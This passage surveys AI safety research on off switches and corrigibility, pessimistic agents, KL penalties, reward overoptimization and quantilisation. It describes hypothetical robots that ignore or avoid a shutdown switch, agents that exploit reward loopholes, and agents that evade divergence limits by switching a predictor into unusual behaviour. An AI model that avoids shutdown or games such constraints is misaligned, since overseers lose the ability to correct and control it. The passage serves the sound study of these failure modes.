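If the robot's prior and its model of the human are correct, it is right to stop deferring to the human, because the action is good 98.7% of the time and the human's mistakes would do more harm than the robot's. But designers want an off switch mainly for cases in which the robot's model is wrong. Suppose the true reward function has no weight in the prior, and every reward function that does have weight rates the action as good. Then p is 1 from the start, and the robot treats any attempt to switch it off as a human error. Like the agent with a dogmatic prior, it also avoids contrary evidence, but in this case no evidence could correct it.

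Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs cases in which such an error is costly. The human's parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One action gives 2 − 52θ and a safe alternative gives 1. With probability 0.1, the robot has a version of the reward function with the wrong sign, 2 + 52θ, and does not know that this could be wrong. The faulty robot always prefers the first action, whatever the human says and whatever it believes about θ. In the 5% of cases where θ is also 1, the human loses 50. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the expected result is

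0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

Carey then adds an off switch that the robot can reach after choosing the first action.

| How the robot treats the switch | What the faulty robot does | Best expected result for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Decides for itself whether to obey | Ignores the command | Negative |
| Has to obey | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Has to obey, but can avoid situations with a switch | Avoids them | Negative |
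| Gets a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a robot with the right reward function | 0 |
| Gets compensation for shutting down, and avoiding the switch costs a little | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Gets compensation for shutting down, and avoiding the switch pays a little | Avoids it | Negative |

The 0.9 comes from a strategy in which the human first recommends the safe action and then orders a shutdown if the robot does something else. A correct robot gets 1 and a faulty one gets 0. Compensation gives the robot whatever it would have expected from continuing, but this works only if the robot loses something by avoiding the switch. For example, a robot that found another use for the switch's parts would gain by removing the switch.

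These examples are consistent with the off-switch game theorem, which assumes that the robot has the right prior and reward model. Carey argues that a designer who could guarantee this would hardly need an off switch. He prefers to rely on one small module that engineers can verify. However, hard-coded obedience also fails if the robot can stay away from the switch, as the third row of the table shows.

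*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of an assistance game, in which every act includes a choice of whether to shut down. The robot should allow a shutdown, neither block nor cause the command, and otherwise pursue its task effectively. As its title indicates, the paper also drops completeness and continuity, two of the axioms behind expected utility. Non-Archimedean utilities, which violate continuity, could rank obeying a shutdown command above any amount of ordinary reward, so no finite error in the rest of the reward function could outweigh it. The robot would still need to recognise a genuine command and have a separate reason not to prevent the human from giving one.

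## Worst-case values and penalties for leaving a reference policy

The robot that was unsure about lava may still take the shortcut across it, because the robot averages over the candidate reward functions. A more cautious robot would judge each plan by the worst candidate it still considers plausible. If it treats harm as plausible at any probability above 0.05, it refuses the shortcut whenever the probability of harm exceeds that threshold, even if the penalty for crossing harmful lava is 2 instead of 10.

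### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply this rule to environments. At each step, their agent does the following:

1. It ranks its models of the environment by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their weights add up to more than a chosen share p, such as 95%.
2. It gives each policy the lowest value the policy has in any of these models, and finds the policy for which this worst-case value is highest.
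3. It draws one model of the environment and one model of a mentor's policy at random from its posterior, and works out what that mentor would achieve in that environment. If the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, the mentor chooses the action.
4. The mentor also chooses if every policy has a worst-case value of 0.

Suppose the agent with two levers assigns a weight of 0.9 to B, where Y gives a reward of 1, and 0.1 to A, where Y gives 0. At p = 85%, it considers only B and pulls Y. At p = 95%, it considers both. Trying Y first then has a worst-case value of 0.6(n − 1) over n pulls, compared with 0.6n for always pulling X. This gap remains however large n is, so the agent never tries Y on its own, even with the patience that made the ordinary agent explore.

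The mentor provides the missing exploration. If the agent knows that the mentor always pulls Y, it draws B with probability 0.9 and calculates that the mentor would average 1 per pull, 0.4 more than its own 0.6. If the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, this 0.4 gain exceeds it a fifth of the time, so the agent asks with probability 0.18 at each step. In B, the mentor's first pull rules out A, and the agent pulls Y from then on.

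Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy both have positive prior weight. They prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor tends to zero. They give no bound on how long either takes.

Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. Let μ_E be a copy of the true environment μ that behaves identically until E happens and gives a reward of 0 for ever afterwards. This is the hell of the dogmatic prior, put to a useful purpose, and again no evidence can refute it before E happens. As long as μ_E is among the plausible models, any plan that causes E at the next step has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent picks something else or hands over to the mentor. The probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most

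(1 − p)/w(μ_E),

where w(μ_E) is the prior weight of the copy. If that weight is 0.001, a share of 95% guarantees nothing, while 99.999% limits the risk to 1%. Letting the mentor choose the first actions helps, because the evidence then raises the weights of μ and μ_E together before the agent takes over.

The theorem is attractive mainly because the designer never has to describe E. It therefore covers disasters nobody has thought of, provided the mentor would not cause them.

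The agent can still behave differently from the mentor. Cohen and Hutter imagine a mentor who tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives a reward of 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time. An observer who tests the choices will therefore become 99% sure that the coin is biased, which would probably never happen with the mentor alone. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only the agent's own action at the moment E happens. The agent's earlier choices can create a situation in which an innocent action by the mentor completes the event.

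### When pessimism freezes the agent or fails to protect

A large class of models contains a copy like μ_E for nearly every event, including harmless ones such as pulling lever X for the thousandth time. If p is high enough, every available action leads to permanent zero reward in some plausible model. All policies then have a worst-case value of 0, so the agent has no basis for choosing among them. It asks its mentor for help if it has one and is otherwise stuck. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent reaches this state only finitely often, assuming that real rewards always exceed some positive number. They also mention a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. A designer who raises p for a stronger guarantee should expect to be asked more often.

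The protection fails if no plausible model contains the danger. The copy may have too little weight to be included, or it may be missing because recognising E takes more time or memory than the models are allowed. The protection also fails if the mentor has already caused E, since the theorem covers only unprecedented events.

A minimum over environments also cannot correct a mistake that all of them share. In the game with ten pulls, the faulty payout rule gives 1 for ten pulls of Y. If every plausible model contains that rule, the worst-case value of exploiting it is still 1. The agent avoids the loophole only if some plausible model predicts that ten pulls of Y will end in disaster. A designer who relies on pessimism therefore needs a prior that gives non-negligible weight to some false theories about why unfamiliar plans are dangerous.

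### Models that leave part of the world open

Cohen and Hutter's agent needs one of its models to be exactly true. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) drops this requirement. Each model in the paper gives a set of probability distributions for every action, like the sets in Wyeth and Hutter's reading of missing probability. A household robot's model could give precise probabilities for how a cup moves but only loose limits on what people will do. A model is true if the world always stays within its limits, so several models can be true at once.

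The value f(a) of an action is the lowest expected reward that any distribution in its set gives. Regret over T rounds compares the agent with the best value a true model guarantees:

T × max_a f(a) − expected total reward.

Suppose that, according to a true model, X gives a reward of 0.6 and a person sets Y's rewards, which must average at least 0.7 on every pull. The guaranteed value is 0.7. An agent with low regret averages about 0.7 or more, even if the person reacts to its earlier choices to keep its rewards as low as possible. The agent may get more if the person is generous.

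For an agent that plays T separate episodes in an environment with finitely many states, Appel and Kosoy's bound on total regret grows as √T, while an earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Going from 10,000 episodes to a million cuts the average regret allowed per episode to a tenth under the new bound and to about a fifth under the old one. Their algorithm takes too much computation to be practical.

This result protects against a wrong model of the world but not a wrong reward function, because the agent knows the reward function from the start. It also offers little protection against irreversible harm. If one action can permanently end all reward, any true model must allow for zero reward after every action. The guaranteed value is then 0, so an agent that takes the harmful action has no regret.

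### A prior over behaviour

Worst-case rules look for danger in models of the world. A designer can instead start from a policy that already behaves acceptably and charge the agent for departing from it. Let π0(y) be the probability that this reference policy produces output y. For a language model, y might be a complete answer and π0 the model before reinforcement learning. The usual charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

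D(π‖π0) = Σ_y π(y) ln(π(y)/π0(y)).

It is zero if the two policies are the same and infinite if π ever produces something that π0 never would. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The agent maximises

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β D(π‖π0),

where r(y) is the reward and β sets the price of departing.

To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

where Z = Σ_y π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β ln Z. If we put this into J, the terms with π0 cancel:

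J(π) = β ln Z − β D(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique maximiser.

For example, suppose π0 produces one output with probability 0.01 and reward 1, and another with probability 0.99 and reward 0. At β = 0.2, the reward multiplies the first output's odds of 1 to 99 by e⁵, about 148, which raises its probability to 60%. At β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the probability is 99.6%. At β = 1, the probability is only 2.7%.

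Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the formula has the form of Bayes' rule. π0 is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the likelihood of the evidence, and π* is the posterior. The evidence is the assumption that the output is good. In their example, r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, π* is the distribution of the original model's texts, given that they are inoffensive. A likelihood cannot exceed one, so rewards must be at most zero for this reading to work. Subtracting a constant from every reward achieves that without changing π*.

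The penalty preserves variety. Without it, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues argue that nobody wants a language model that always writes the same thing, even if the reward is exactly right. They credit the method's success more to the penalty than to maximising reward.

But the designer chooses the strength of the evidence. Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 squares the likelihood ratio, as if the agent had counted the same evidence twice. And if the reward is wrong, the update moves the policy towards the error even though it follows Bayes' rule exactly.

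### How the intended reward rises and then falls

With rewards between 0 and 1, π* never makes an output more than exp(1/β) times as likely as π0 does. By the earlier bound on average error, the penalty limits the damage from errors in a reward that is accurate on average under π0. But at β = 0.1, exp(1/β) is about 22,000, so the limit is weak.

The game with ten pulls shows the effect. Let π0 pull levers at random, as the designer did when testing the payout rule.

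| β | Divergence from π0 (nats) | Probability of the faulty sequence | Specified value | Intended value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No departure | 0 | 0.1% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 8.2% | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 0.05 | 4.7 | 62% | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| 0.02 | 6.9 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.01 |

At first the agent mostly learns to pull X more often, which is what the designer wants. As the penalty weakens, the agent shifts to exploiting the loophole. The specified value rises throughout, so the designer can't use it to detect the shift.

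*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this pattern in language models and called the decline overoptimization. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so the experimenters replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model. They trained a proxy reward model on its judgements, then optimised language models against the proxy. They used reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Too much optimisation lowered the gold score with both methods.

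For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

R = d(a − b ln d),

where d is the square root of the divergence, and a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and is back at its starting level when d is e times as large, which is about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. It measured quality by GPT-4's judgements. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in the divergence, but a quadratic in d fit about as well, so the exact formula may not mean much. Correcting for answer length did not stop quality from declining.

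These curves describe an experiment after someone has measured the true score, but a designer who has only the proxy needs to know beforehand where the peak will be. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments varied the amount of preference data without finding a clear law for its effect. It still describes accurate scaling laws as yet to be developed.

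### Rare and enormous errors

The bound of exp(1/β) depends on rewards being bounded. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine unbounded rewards. They write the proxy reward as the intended utility plus an error, and find that the result depends on how quickly large errors become rare under π0. An error is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

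Suppose errors above t have a probability of 1/t³ under the reference policy. A policy that makes errors above 1,000 happen 1% of the time, instead of once in a billion, gains at least 10 in average reward at a divergence of about 0.15 nats. A policy that produces errors above a million needs only one in 100,000 outputs for the same gain, at a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. The agent can therefore gain any amount of proxy reward with almost no penalty, while its outputs stay nearly the same and are no more useful. With a light tail, such as a probability of e^(−t), both policies would have a divergence of about 10 nats.

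Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises the intended utility without limit if that utility has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of it. An error that merely averages zero at every level of utility is not enough. Suppose utility follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and errors have a standard deviation of 2, but only where utility lies between −1 and 1. Almost every output with an extremely high proxy reward then comes from that middle range, so selecting for high reward brings no utility in the limit.

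Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and both appeared light-tailed. The researchers also searched for inputs that the larger model overrates. A policy that used the best of these inputs 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward. They could not search all possible inputs, and they doubt that errors are independent of utility in practice. If the errors were independent, light tails would rule out the decline measured in 2022.

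A designer can remove heavy tails by capping the reward, as with the levers, whose rewards range from 0 to 1. But a cap can misstate the goal. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

### A reference policy that is only a prediction

So far, π0 has been the trusted policy itself. For a language model, π0 is instead a prediction of what people would write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent can stay close to such a prediction without staying close to the people it predicts. Suppose a person never presses a certain button, but the predictor gives pressing it a probability of 0.001. An agent that presses it with probability 0.001 has zero divergence from the predictor but infinite divergence from the person.

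This gap matters most in new situations. Suppose a Bayesian imitator with a simplicity prior has watched people for years in a place where it never snows. For each of its hypotheses about them, it has another that predicts the same behavior until it snows, and then whatever behavior earns the most reward. Both have predicted every action equally well. If the addition takes 20 bits to write, the second hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the first's weight and keeps that ratio until it snows.

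An agent that waits for snow and then follows the reward-maximising plan diverges from the imitator by at most about 20 bits (14 nats) in total, however long it runs and however much it departs from what people would do. Over 10,000 steps, this averages 0.0014 nats per step. Cohen and colleagues prove the general result for any event that is simple to describe and has not yet happened. More training data hardly helps, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any unbounded computable function.

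They tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral. The agent wrote a teacher's lines, Mixtral wrote a student's, and the reward was another model's rating of how positive the student's replies were. Each conversation had 256 tokens, which are words or parts of words. The agent could diverge from Mixtral's own predictions by a total of at most 10 or 20 nats.

The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Once the silence had begun, Mixtral also predicted more of it, so most of the divergence came from the first few empty lines. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly ignores the student. Silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget.

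| Comparison by GPT-3.5 | Judged better |
|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% |

This result supports the claim that an agent can use a small budget to switch a predictor into a simple, unusual pattern. It doesn't test the claim that near-optimal plans are simple because they are optimal, since silence would be simple under any reward. The result also comes from a single task with an older model and a crude reward.

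Other measures of distance can be worse. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. If it is limited to 0.01, the agent can still move 1% of its probability to an action the trusted policy would never take. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only the actions with the highest specified value become more likely, even if the reference policy is perfect.

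The proposed remedy uses the worst-case rule again. A pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. If one model assigns 0.9, 0.1 and 0 to three actions and another assigns 0.8, 0 and 0.2, the imitator assigns 0.8, 0 and 0. It asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. An agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a limit on divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the person.

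The agent may have no action it is allowed to take, in which case a person has to step in. It asks for help less often over time, since the sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities is finite. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator well at a practical scale, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend a simple collection of models where mistakes could be catastrophic.

### Quantilisation

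Jessica Taylor proposed a different way to use a reference policy, called a quantiliser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and whose utility doesn't depend on whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser ranks the reference policy's plans by specified utility and picks one at random from the top share q, instead of looking for the most profitable plan. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines it so that plans tied at the threshold divide the remaining probability in proportion to their probability under the reference policy, π0.

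The quantiliser makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it is under π0. If the expected harm under π0 is c, and harm is never negative, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most c/q. Suppose one in a million ordinary trading plans would crash the market. With q = 1%, the chance that the quantiliser picks such a plan is at most one in 10,000, however much the crash would earn the agent.

In the game with ten pulls, the top 1% of random sequences consists of the faulty sequence, which has ten X's, and most of the probability of the ten sequences with nine X's. The quantiliser picks the faulty sequence about 10% of the time and has an intended value of 0.74. Its divergence from π0 is about 4.4 nats. A penalised agent with a similar divergence (β = 0.05) has an intended value of only 0.30, because the exponential makes the faulty sequence about 45 times as likely as any single sequence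 with nine X's. The quantiliser's choice does not depend on how far a plan lies above the threshold, so it is also insensitive to heavy-tailed errors.

The advantage disappears if errors are more common than q. If 20 of the 1,024 sequences wrongly received a reward of 1, they would fill the top 1%, and the intended value would be close to zero. A larger q gives more protection but less improvement over π0. Everitt and colleagues leave open how an agent could adjust the threshold of their related method as it learns.

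Whether the agent applies the rule to whole plans or to single steps also matters. Ten independent choices, each from the top 1%, can make a particular sequence 10²⁰ times as likely as under π0. To keep the limit at 100, the agent has to rank complete plans and draw one from the top 1%. The reference policy must then be safe over the whole length of a plan, and if it is learned by imitation, it must also assign accurate, very low probabilities to plans that no one carries out in its training data.
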